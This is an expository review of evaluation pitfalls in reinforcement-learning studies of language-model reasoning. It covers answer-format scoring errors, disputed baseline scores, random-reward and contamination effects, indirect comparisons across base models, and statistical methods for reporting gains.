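An error in the test set-up distorts a reported gain most when it affects the model's score before training but not after. Suppose a base model solves 64 of 100 problems, but the scoring program marks 15 of those answers wrong because of their format, so the model scores 49%. Training then teaches the model to use the required format and to solve 6 more problems, which raises its score to 70%. The paper reports a gain of 21 points, but 15 of them come from the change in format.

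A test can miss correct answers in several ways. The prompt may use a chat template that a pretrained-only model has never learned to follow. The model may solve the problem but keep writing until it reaches the token limit, without giving a final answer in the required place. It may also write "the answer is 6" when the scoring program checks only inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer. RL quickly makes these failures less common, because an answer that the program cannot read earns no reward.

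In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), RL mainly taught answer formatting during the first 15 training steps, whether the reward depended on correctness or on format alone. Longer training can improve more than formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient score that didn't require the trained format.

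In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, that low starting scores had distorted the results of seven popular RL papers. Many of the essay's comparison scores came from the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu had worked on, and others came from the developers of the Qwen models.

Most of the seven papers gave the base model a lower score than these sources did. In several cases, the model's score after RL was lower than the base model's better-measured score. The essay concludes that the size of the real improvements is unclear, and that better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing might achieve as much without training.

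One of the seven was *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and the model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on only a different problem, about wind pressure on a sail, also worked well. The base model could already do nearly all of that problem, and the answer used for training, 12.8, was slightly wrong (the correct value is about 12.7).

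Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the improvement comes from fixing the format, even when the model is trained on a full dataset. They also found that training on some single examples, including the sail problem, brought gains beyond those from fixing the format. But placing one worked example in the prompt raised the 7B model from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training.

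Some of the essay's own comparisons are uneven. The Qwen developers got their scores using prompts with several worked examples, while some of the trained models were tested with none. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

### The dispute over one starting score

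*Spurious Rewards*, the paper that drew the most attention, reported large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B even with random rewards. It put the model's starting score on MATH-500 at about 49%, whereas the essay used 64.3%, the figure from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

A reader of the essay objected that 49% was believable, since Qwen's own report gave only 55.4%, with four worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% figure was for the full MATH test set, not MATH-500, on which two other papers had measured the model at 63.6% and 64.8%.

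The reply doesn't fully settle the matter, because MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 of the full set's 5,000 problems, and scores on the two should rarely differ by more than about 4 points. Most of the gap between 55.4% and 64.3% must therefore come from the test set-up. Other groups have published even lower scores, such as the 37.2% in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025). Published starting scores for this model thus span almost 28 points, about as much as the 28.8-point gain that *Spurious Rewards* reported with correct rewards.

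The reader's more serious objection was that a better set-up might raise every score by the same amount. If it added 15 points both before and after training, the gain would not change. Running both models in the better set-up would test this. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

Indirect evidence suggests that the standard set-up does not raise all scores equally. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested three other RL models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500. The *Spurious Rewards* model trained with correct rewards reached about 78% in that paper's own set-up. If the standard set-up added 15 points to every score, we would expect similar models to score above 90% in it.

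The 1.5B models show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues' trained model scored 73.6% in their own set-up, and a similar model, Oat-Zero-1.5B, scored 73.5% in the standard one. Before training, the scores were almost 16 points apart. These are different training runs, so the comparison proves nothing about any one paper, but it suggests that the poorer set-ups mainly lowered the base models' scores, and that RL typically added 12 to 15 points to the 7B model's MATH-500 score instead of nearly 29.

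### Scoring the same answers twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, tested the objection on published models. Lyu generated answers from each base model and its RL-trained version, then scored the same text twice, once with answer-extraction programs copied from public code and once with a program that accepts a stated answer either in a box or in the surrounding text. Because the text is the same, any difference in the measured gain from RL training comes from the scoring.

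On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the measured gain from RL was 30.6 points with a scoring program that reads only boxed answers, but 9.8 points with Lyu's program. On one question, the base model wrote that the correct answer was B and the trained model put B in a box, so the box-only program marked only the trained model correct.

Lyu pooled 46 comparisons on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using four pairs of 7B models trained on mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points when measured with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's program, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. When language models read a sample of the answers instead, that share was 77%. The essay's explanation therefore holds for these models and benchmarks.

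On MATH-500 and GSM8K, however, both the base models and the trained ones boxed nearly all their answers, and format accounted for almost none of the gain when programs graded the boxed answer. Only one of Lyu's two prompts asked for a box, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's default instructions also ask for one, so these results don't show how many answers that model would lose on MATH-500 if nothing asked for a box. Only one larger pair, a 32B base model and its trained version, had a gain to divide between format and other causes, and only about 2% of it came from format.

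The result also depends on which public program does the scoring. The same ARC-Challenge answers showed a gain of only 1.0 point when scored with Qwen's program, which can find answer letters in ordinary text, and a loss of 1.8 points when scored with a program that looks for a line beginning "Answer:". Lyu's program missed some of the base model's answers, so even the 9.8-point gain is probably too high. These figures don't correct any published result, because Lyu chose the prompts and didn't reproduce the developers' evaluations.

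### Base models that may not be trying to answer

A pretrained-only model may not have a single correct starting score. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is correct. Because textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of the mistake, a model given a question and the word "Answer:" may produce a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. A test would mark that answer as incorrect, but this is weak evidence about whether the model could have solved the problem.

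A standard set-up doesn't remove this difficulty. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest, the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. Instruction tuning is unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics. Lyu had to exclude the same pretrained model from the main result because nearly all its outputs reached the token limit.

Even the 51.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is uncertain. Its three runs had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, but random sampling on 500 questions should produce one of about 2 points at most. Something other than the seed may have changed between runs, or the model may have switched between ways of answering.

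Models with further training can also be hard to measure. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. Before this training, the model scored lower in their tests than its developer had reported. They reported the gap, noted that it did not prove an error in either study, and published a script that reproduces their numbers.

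With training, the model's average score rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 means passing every unit test and a response without a proper code block scores −0.25. Plesner and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully separate the effect of better formatting from that of better programming, because early responses often failed to finish within the token limit.

One of their controls gives a rough idea of how much formatting contributes. The training program randomly inverted half of the test results, so the only consistent signal was the penalty for a missing code block. The best scores in these runs still averaged 0.60, but varied widely between runs.

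### What the released models still don't share

Hochlehnert and colleagues' broadest conclusion is that SFT on reasoning solutions generalises better than RL. OpenThinker, an SFT model, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from. None of the RL models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by more than 2 points on that exam.

The shared test set-up cannot show that SFT caused the difference. OpenThinker was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while the RL models were trained mainly on their own graded answers. In the retest, OpenThinker could also write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while the models based on Qwen2.5-Math were limited to 4,096. SFT and RL can also work together, as they did in the controlled experiments by Limozin and colleagues.

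Comparing models with the same starting point is safer. Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR both began as R1-Distill-1.5B, so the retest is good evidence that DeepScaleR is the better model. But their developers used different training problems and amounts of training, so DeepScaleR's lead doesn't show that its RL algorithm is better.

Controlling the prompt, seeds and hardware also doesn't correct for test questions that a base model has already seen. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem and asked them to complete and solve it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025, which suggests that it had memorised many problems from MATH-500, the older test. Every model trained from it starts with the same advantage on MATH-500.

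## The same method on different base models

Many of the RL results in the last section came from a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested how much the reward contributes to such gains by replacing the correct answers in the training data with worse and worse substitutes, and found that the model still improved.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on the same problems under five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

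| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The base model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| The most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

A team that tested coin-toss rewards only on this model could have reported a new training method that gained 21 points. The same reward failed on other models. OLMo2-7B improved only when correct answers earned the reward, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with the more informative rewards. For Qwen, the benefit also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the four substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers did clearly better. Qwen's starting score on MATH-500 is probably too low, as the dispute over it suggests, so some of each gain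 on that test may come from format.

Training with random rewards can improve a model. This is surprising because GRPO scores each answer against its group, so random rewards should push the model in no particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which caps how far one update can change a token's probability. They argue that the cap favours whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes Python code in the middle of a solution, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

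Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and removing it often improved the results. Shao and colleagues had found that removing it usually prevented the gain, so the mechanism is still uncertain.

The code habit also gives a simple example of a method whose effect depends on the base model. Shao and colleagues made several models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without training them.

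| Model | Ordinary prompt, MATH-500 (%) | Forced opening (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 | −21.6 |

How much the opening helps depends on the model. It helps one of the first two models about as much as it hurts the other, although both come from the same developer and are the same size. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its answers, and was less accurate with code than without it.

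### Questions seen before, or skill already there

There are two main explanations for Qwen's large gains from bad rewards. One is that the test questions were in its pretraining data (contamination), so training only has to bring out memorized answers. The other is that Qwen was already good at mathematics, and almost any training makes it use that skill more reliably.

The strongest evidence for contamination comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Like Tu and colleagues, they gave models only part of each MATH-500 problem, in this case the first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the whole question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a May 2025 test newer than both models, neither could complete a single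 problem. This pattern is hard to explain without contamination.

To test whether memorised questions caused the gains, Wu, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic that could not have been in its original training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains.

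Unlike the MATH-500 problems, the new problems were unseen, but they were also long calculations with many decimal places, on which the model almost never got a perfect score. Random rewards might have failed because the model lacked the skill to do these calculations rather than because it hadn't memorized the answers. Separating the two explanations requires questions that a model has not seen but can already answer.

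Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for such questions. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with several kinds of reward, and sorted the tests in advance by contamination and skill. They measured contamination with the same method of cutting problems short, and skill with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@k counts abilities that a model has but doesn't show on most attempts.

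The useful tests came from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles that depend little on outside knowledge. Each of its Operation questions defines a new mathematical operation and asks for a calculation with it. Neither model could complete any of these questions when given a fragment, but both had high pass@k on them. The table compares Operation with MATH-500 and Cipher, another KOR-Bench category, in which both models were weak.

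| Model and test | Signs of contamination | Prior skill | Start (%) | Correct rewards (points) | Random rewards (points) | Wrong-answer rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | High | 40.8 | +30.2 | +16.7 | +16.2 |
| Qwen, Operation | None | High | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 | +33.6 |
| Llama, Operation | None | High | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 | +9.6 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | Low | 32.5 | +6.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 |
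| Qwen, Cipher | None | Low | 4.8 | +15.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama, Cipher | None | Low | 8.4 | +3.2 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

In the Operation rows, random rewards helped both models, including Llama, which they had harmed on MATH-500. So these gains don't require contamination. Only correct rewards helped in every row.

Skill doesn't always predict the gains, though. Random rewards raised Qwen from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which it was weak. On Counterfactual, the other KOR-Bench category where both models were skilled, random rewards raised Llama's score by only 0.8 points, and rewarding wrong answers hurt both models. Format is also a possible confound, because this Qwen model was only pretrained while the Llama model was instruction-tuned. Rewarding format alone raised Qwen's score by 14.5 points on MATH-500, nearly as much as random rewards did, but by only 10.0 on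 Operation, so format can explain less of the 26.4-point gain there.

Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They argue that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. But by their own formula, random rewards provide no useful signal on average, however strong the model is. Writing fewer wrong answers could explain why training harms strong models less, but not why it improves them. The Llama model also isn't a clean test of contamination, since Chen and colleagues report signs that both its base model and its teacher were exposed to MATH-500 in training.

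In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled the training more tightly. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the developers had switched to more task-focused data. They trained each version 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points on newly generated arithmetic problems, and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models.

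Contamination may still explain much of the results on MATH-500 itself. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced activity inside Qwen2.5 models after training with bad rewards and found a group of middle layers that triggers the recall of memorised solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Under either explanation, a large gain for Qwen on an old mathematics test is weak evidence that the training method taught the model anything.

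The warning applies to serious self-improvement methods as well as to coin tosses. When Wu, Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen for agreeing with its own majority vote, its MATH-500 score rose 28.6 points, almost as much as when they rewarded correct answers. On SynLogic, the majority-vote reward added 1.3 points, while rewarding correct answers added 41.1. Training on one selected problem raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 24.4 points but lowered Llama's by 2.2.

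### Changing the model or changing the prompt

The base model also affects the final score directly, often more than any method does. Nitarach measured this in AIMO 3, a 2026 competition with 50 olympiad-level problems and a limit of five hours on one GPU. The standard system took a weighted vote over eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs.

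Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and keeping everything else the same, lowered the average over three runs by 8.3 problems (about 17 percentage points) to 31.0. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts instead of eight lowered the score further, to 26 problems, because each attempt had less time.

No prompt change came close. Nitarach tried giving the eight voters different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, hoping to make their mistakes less alike. The best result was 41, from a prompt that told the model to write code first, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. Nitarach estimates that prompts change the score by about 2 problems either way. That is a loose summary, since single runs ranged from 1.7 above the average to 5.3 below it, but the unchanged system also ranged from 34 to 42. Most prompts had only one run, so the tests could easily have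 missed small benefits.

If two papers use different base models, comparing their final scores mostly compares the models. The natural remedy is to subtract each paper's baseline score and compare the gains.

### Comparing methods that never shared a base model

Medical researchers have the same problem when one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with a placebo, but no trial compares A with B. In *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997), Bucher and colleagues described a solution called an indirect comparison, which compares each drug's advantage over the placebo. They warned against simply comparing the patients who took A with those who took B, because the two trials may have enrolled different kinds of patients.

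For language models, let A(X) be the accuracy of method A on base model X, and let C be a baseline that both papers ran, such as a single attempt by the untrained model. If one paper tested A only on X and the other tested B only on Y, the indirect estimate of A's lead over B is

$$I = [A(X)-C(X)] - [B(Y)-C(Y)]$$

What someone using model X wants to know is A(X) − B(X), which is the same as

$$[A(X)-C(X)] - [B(X)-C(X)]$$

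Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the error of the indirect estimate for X:

$$[B(X)-C(X)] - [B(Y)-C(Y)]$$

The estimate's error for X is the difference between B's gain on X, which nobody measured, and its gain on Y. The estimate is therefore right for X only if B gains as much on X as on Y, and right for Y only if the same is true of A. For it to be right for both models, each method's gain over the baseline must be the same on both.

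The experiments with random rewards show how badly this can fail. These are the MATH-500 scores from *Mirage or Method?*:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 26.8 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 38.6 |

Suppose one paper had reported only the 16.7-point gain from random rewards on Qwen, and another only the 6.1-point gain from correct rewards on Llama. The indirect comparison would put random rewards ahead by 10.6 points. In the full table, random rewards are behind correct rewards by 13.5 points on Qwen and 11.8 on Llama. For Qwen, the estimate is off by 24.1 points, which is the difference between the gains from correct rewards on the two models.

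The two direct comparisons nearly agree. Running both methods on either model alone would have ranked them correctly and shown a gap of roughly the right size.

An indirect comparison can also work well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested RL and power sampling on three base models. Power sampling draws answers in a way that favours solutions to which the base model assigns high probability. On MATH-500, it gained 2.4 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.6 on Qwen3-8B and 3.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, while RL gained between 13.1 and 13.3 on all three. Someone who knew only the RL result for Llama and the power-sampling result for Qwen3-4B would have estimated RL's lead at 10.8 points. The actual lead was 10.9 on Qwen3-4B and 9.6 on Llama. But we know that each method's gains were similar across models only because Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on every model, which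 makes the indirect estimate unnecessary.

In medicine, an effect modifier is a trait, such as age, that changes how much a treatment helps. *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate* explains that an indirect comparison can go wrong when effect modifiers differ between trials. For a language model, likely modifiers include prior skill, instruction tuning and exposure to the test questions. These are hard to check because developers rarely publish pretraining data.

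Choosing base models with the same starting score isn't enough for a fair comparison, because the same training can improve them by very different amounts. Two of the OLMo versions that Mao and colleagues tested scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other.

It also isn't obvious that a method's gain should be the same number of percentage points on every base model. Bucher's method usually works with odds ratios, according to *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison*. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. The same multiplication takes a model from 90% to only 93.1%. A method could therefore have a constant effect in odds and a very uneven one in points, or the reverse. In the example above, the wrong method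 still looks better when gains are measured in odds, because random rewards multiplied Qwen's odds by 1.96 and correct rewards multiplied Llama's by 1.31.

Both papers must also define the baseline the same way. If one subtracts the score of a single attempt and the other subtracts the score of a vote over eight attempts, the two gains can't be compared directly.

Even when the assumptions hold, the result is imprecise because the errors in all four scores add up. *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* gives the usual rule that, under simple assumptions, an indirect comparison needs four times as many trials as a direct one to be equally precise.

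### Every method on every base model

The better design is crossed, meaning that researchers run every method on every base model. The smallest useful version has two methods and two model families. If both methods require training, this takes four training runs, compared with two when each paper uses its own model.

The two extra training runs check the assumption that gains carry over from one model to the other, and they also make the comparison more precise. Suppose each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The indirect estimate then has a standard error of 4 points, a direct comparison on one model has 2.8, and the average of the two direct comparisons in a crossed design has 2. The crossed design therefore halves the uncertainty of the indirect estimate without relying on the assumption.

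If A wins on both models, its lead is less likely to be specific to one of them. If A wins on one and B on the other, the average is misleading because the better method depends on the model. These cases are hard to tell apart in small experiments. With the same standard errors, the difference between A's lead on X and its lead on Y has a standard error of 4 points, so the leads would have to differ by about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

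The second model should differ from the first in family, not just in size. Shao and colleagues found that models within a family tended to respond alike, probably because they share pretraining data, so two Qwen models may share contamination. The ranking of training methods can also change with model size, but testing that requires a third model. OLMo is a good choice for the second family because its training data is public, so researchers can search it for the test questions. At least one test should be newer than every model in the experiment.

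Each method also needs its own tuning on each model, or the crossed design will repeat the unequal learning rates of earlier comparisons four times. For RL methods, the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding a run with meaningless rewards as a control. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that control would have raised the gain a method must beat from zero to 21.4 points.

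## How to report a gain so that readers can judge its size

Even in a well-controlled experiment, which method looks better can depend on the number used to report the gain. In an invented example, method A raises its base model from 40% to 52%, and method B raises a different base model from 70% to 79%.

| Measure of gain | A: 40% to 52% | B: 70% to 79% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12 | 9 |
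| Rise relative to the starting score | 30% | 13% |
| Errors removed | 20% | 30% |
| Log-odds | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Both teams could truthfully claim "a 30% improvement", because A's accuracy rose by 30% of its starting value and B removed 30% of its errors.

### Points, errors and odds

Percentage points are the best default because they convert directly into a number of answers. On a 1,000-question test, A's gain of 12 points means 120 more correct answers, and B's gain of 9 points means 90 more. Each figure is the number of questions the model newly gets right minus the number it newly gets wrong. But a model that starts at 95% can't gain more than 5 points with any method.

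The share of errors removed is more useful when one failure ruins a longer job. If each step of a task fails independently at these rates, B's gain takes its model 43% further on average before the first failure, and A's takes its model 25% further. This measure becomes unreliable close to 100%, because mistakes in the answer key then make up a large share of the recorded errors. If 2% of a benchmark's questions have wrong keys, a rise from 95% to 97% removes 40% of the recorded errors but two-thirds of those that a better model could fix.

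The log-odds of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), and the gain is the difference between the log-odds before and after the method is applied. This measure suits comparisons across very different starting scores if a method multiplies the odds of success by about the same factor at any starting score. A and B both multiply the odds by about 1.6, which is a log-odds gain of about 0.5. Near 0% or 100%, small changes in score produce large log-odds gains. On a 500-question test, going from 99.0% to 99.8% means only four more correct answers, but the log-odds gain is 1.6, over three times A's.

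None of these measures shows whether A or B is better, since that depends on how each would do on the other's base model. A paper should print the scores before and after, so that readers can calculate all four measures.

### Converting a gain into computation

Another option is to ask how much more computation the baseline would need to do as well. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain and define it in terms of training:

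1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the method.
2. Measure its score with the method.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model without the method would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the verifier's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. Training the verifier added only about 0.05% to the original training computation, but answering a question took about 200 times as much computation as before. A paper that reports compute-equivalent gain should therefore also report the computation used per answer.

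The measure can also give very large values. For a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1,700 on MATH, and 1,200,000 with majority voting added. On GSM8K, the estimates were 5 and 6. They consider some of their estimates implausibly high. When larger models score barely higher on a test, even a modest improvement in score appears equivalent to an enormous amount of training. The ratio can also change with model size, so a value measured on a small model may not apply to a large one.

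The same idea works for methods that add computation when answering, as most of those compared here do. The ratio is then the number of tokens the baseline needs to match the method's score, divided by the number the method uses, and a ratio above 1 favours the method. In Mirzaei's tests of the 3B model on MATH-500, one greedy attempt scored higher than Self-Refine with about a fifth of the tokens, so Self-Refine's ratio was at most about 0.2, although the two scores differ by only four questions. If the baseline is voting and its score levels off below the method's, the ratio can't be calculated, and the paper should instead report the largest number of answers it used in a vote.

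### An interval for the difference

Suppose a refinement method raises a model's score from 70% to 73% on 500 questions: 40 wrong answers become right and 25 right answers become wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those the test might have contained, in order to estimate how much the 3-point gain would vary with a different sample.

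Because both systems answered the same questions, the calculation can use the difference on each one: +1 for a rescue, −1 for a regression and 0 for the other 435. With R rescues, D regressions and N questions, the standard error of the gain is very nearly

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{R+D-(R-D)^2/N}}{N}$$

The standard error is √64.55/500, or 1.61 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3-point gain, from −0.15 to 6.15 points. The method may well help, but the interval narrowly includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

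A simpler check, McNemar's test, treats each changed answer as a coin toss. If rescues and regressions were equally likely, 65 changes would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25 about 8% of the time. The exact version of the test is safer when only a few answers change.

The same 3-point gain can be much more or less certain, depending on how many answers changed:

| Rescues | Regressions | Gain (points) | 95% interval (points) |
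|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.0 | −0.2 to 6.2 |
| 100 | 85 | 3.0 | −2.3 to 8.3 |

If a paper prints only "70%" and "73%", a reader can't tell which row applies. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives an interval from −2.6 to 8.6 points, nearly twice as wide as the paired one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a better shortcut, based on comparisons of many thousands of pairs of models. When each model answers every question once, the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. Here that would be 2.05 points, so a gain would have to exceed about 4 points to be distinguishable from chance. The shortcut is probably too cautious for a method that revises the baseline's own drafts, since most of those answers stay the same.

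All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. The multilingual benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller grouped the translations together, the standard error of a real model's score nearly doubled. It tripled on DROP, which has several questions about each passage.

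### What has to vary

An interval accounts only for the things that varied in the experiment or that the calculation treats as random, so how wide it should be depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the interval has to cover |
|---|---|
| This model scores higher on these exact questions | Sampled answers |
| This model is better at questions of this kind | Questions and sampled answers |
| This training method is better on this base model | Training runs as well |
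| This method is better on base models in general | Base models as well |

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each system 30 times, and the scores overlapped so much that comparing single runs could reverse the systems' order. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In an idealised case from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of a score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

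Averaging helps more in a paired comparison, where two models are compared question by question. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, an unpaired comparison of two models scoring near 50% can detect a difference of at least about 11 points. Pairing lowers this minimum to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a shortcut for removing the noise, because it changes how the model behaves and can increase the variance that averaging repeated answers can't remove. If a model always gives its most likely answer, a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time is now right every time, and one it got right 40% of the time is now always wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance that remains after averaging.

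Some papers repeat a test many times and report only the spread between runs, which omits the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Thirty-two runs on AIME still cover only 30 problems. If a model's chances of solving those problems were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the choice of problems alone would give its score a standard error of about 5 points, however many times the test was run. The difference between two similar models on the same problems would vary less.

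Training involves chance, including in the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

That 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they had measured from single runs, and larger than the ±3.4-point margin of error they estimated from using 1,000 questions. Formatting may explain some of the low score, because that model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. But researchers who had run only that seed would have blamed the recipe for the low score.

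The number of runs that each method needs is roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{3.24\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The constant 3.24 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. With σ at 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. They couldn't afford either. Three runs also give only a rough idea of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

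### Why one run per method cannot rank methods

Mendi and Bent (2026) show in *Why2Speak* that a statistically significant result can mislead. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, and measured how much its decisions depended on its written reasoning. Three runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant when tested across questions, but the second was in the opposite direction from the other two.

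The tests were correct about the individual models. A question-level interval can show that one trained model differs from another, but with one run per method, the data don't show how much two runs of the same method would differ. More questions would only measure those two models more precisely. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run, rather than the question, as the experimental unit when they compare rewards.

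The question-level interval is enough for a reader deciding which of two released models to download, but not for one deciding how to train a new model, who needs to know what result to expect from another training run.

Training isn't always this erratic. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which applies a self-improvement method to a small Gemma model, reports a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points across three seeds on every benchmark. A team can't know in advance how much its results will vary between runs, so it has to repeat at least one configuration.

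Reporting only the best run can mislead readers about the size of a gain. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 model 32 times with random rewards, using prompts formatted like the test task. The score rose by more than 10 points in 4 runs and fell by more than 10 points in 12. A paper that reported only the best run would have shown a large gain, even though large drops were more common.

Both methods in a comparison need repeated training runs. *RealGuard* (2026) presents a model that screens for harmful content and tests it over three training runs at each of three sizes. All nine runs beat the rival, and the average leads of 1.0 to 1.8 points are large compared with the spread between runs. But the test treats the rival's score as exact, so it compares a method with one trained model and can't show how the rival's method would do if trained again.

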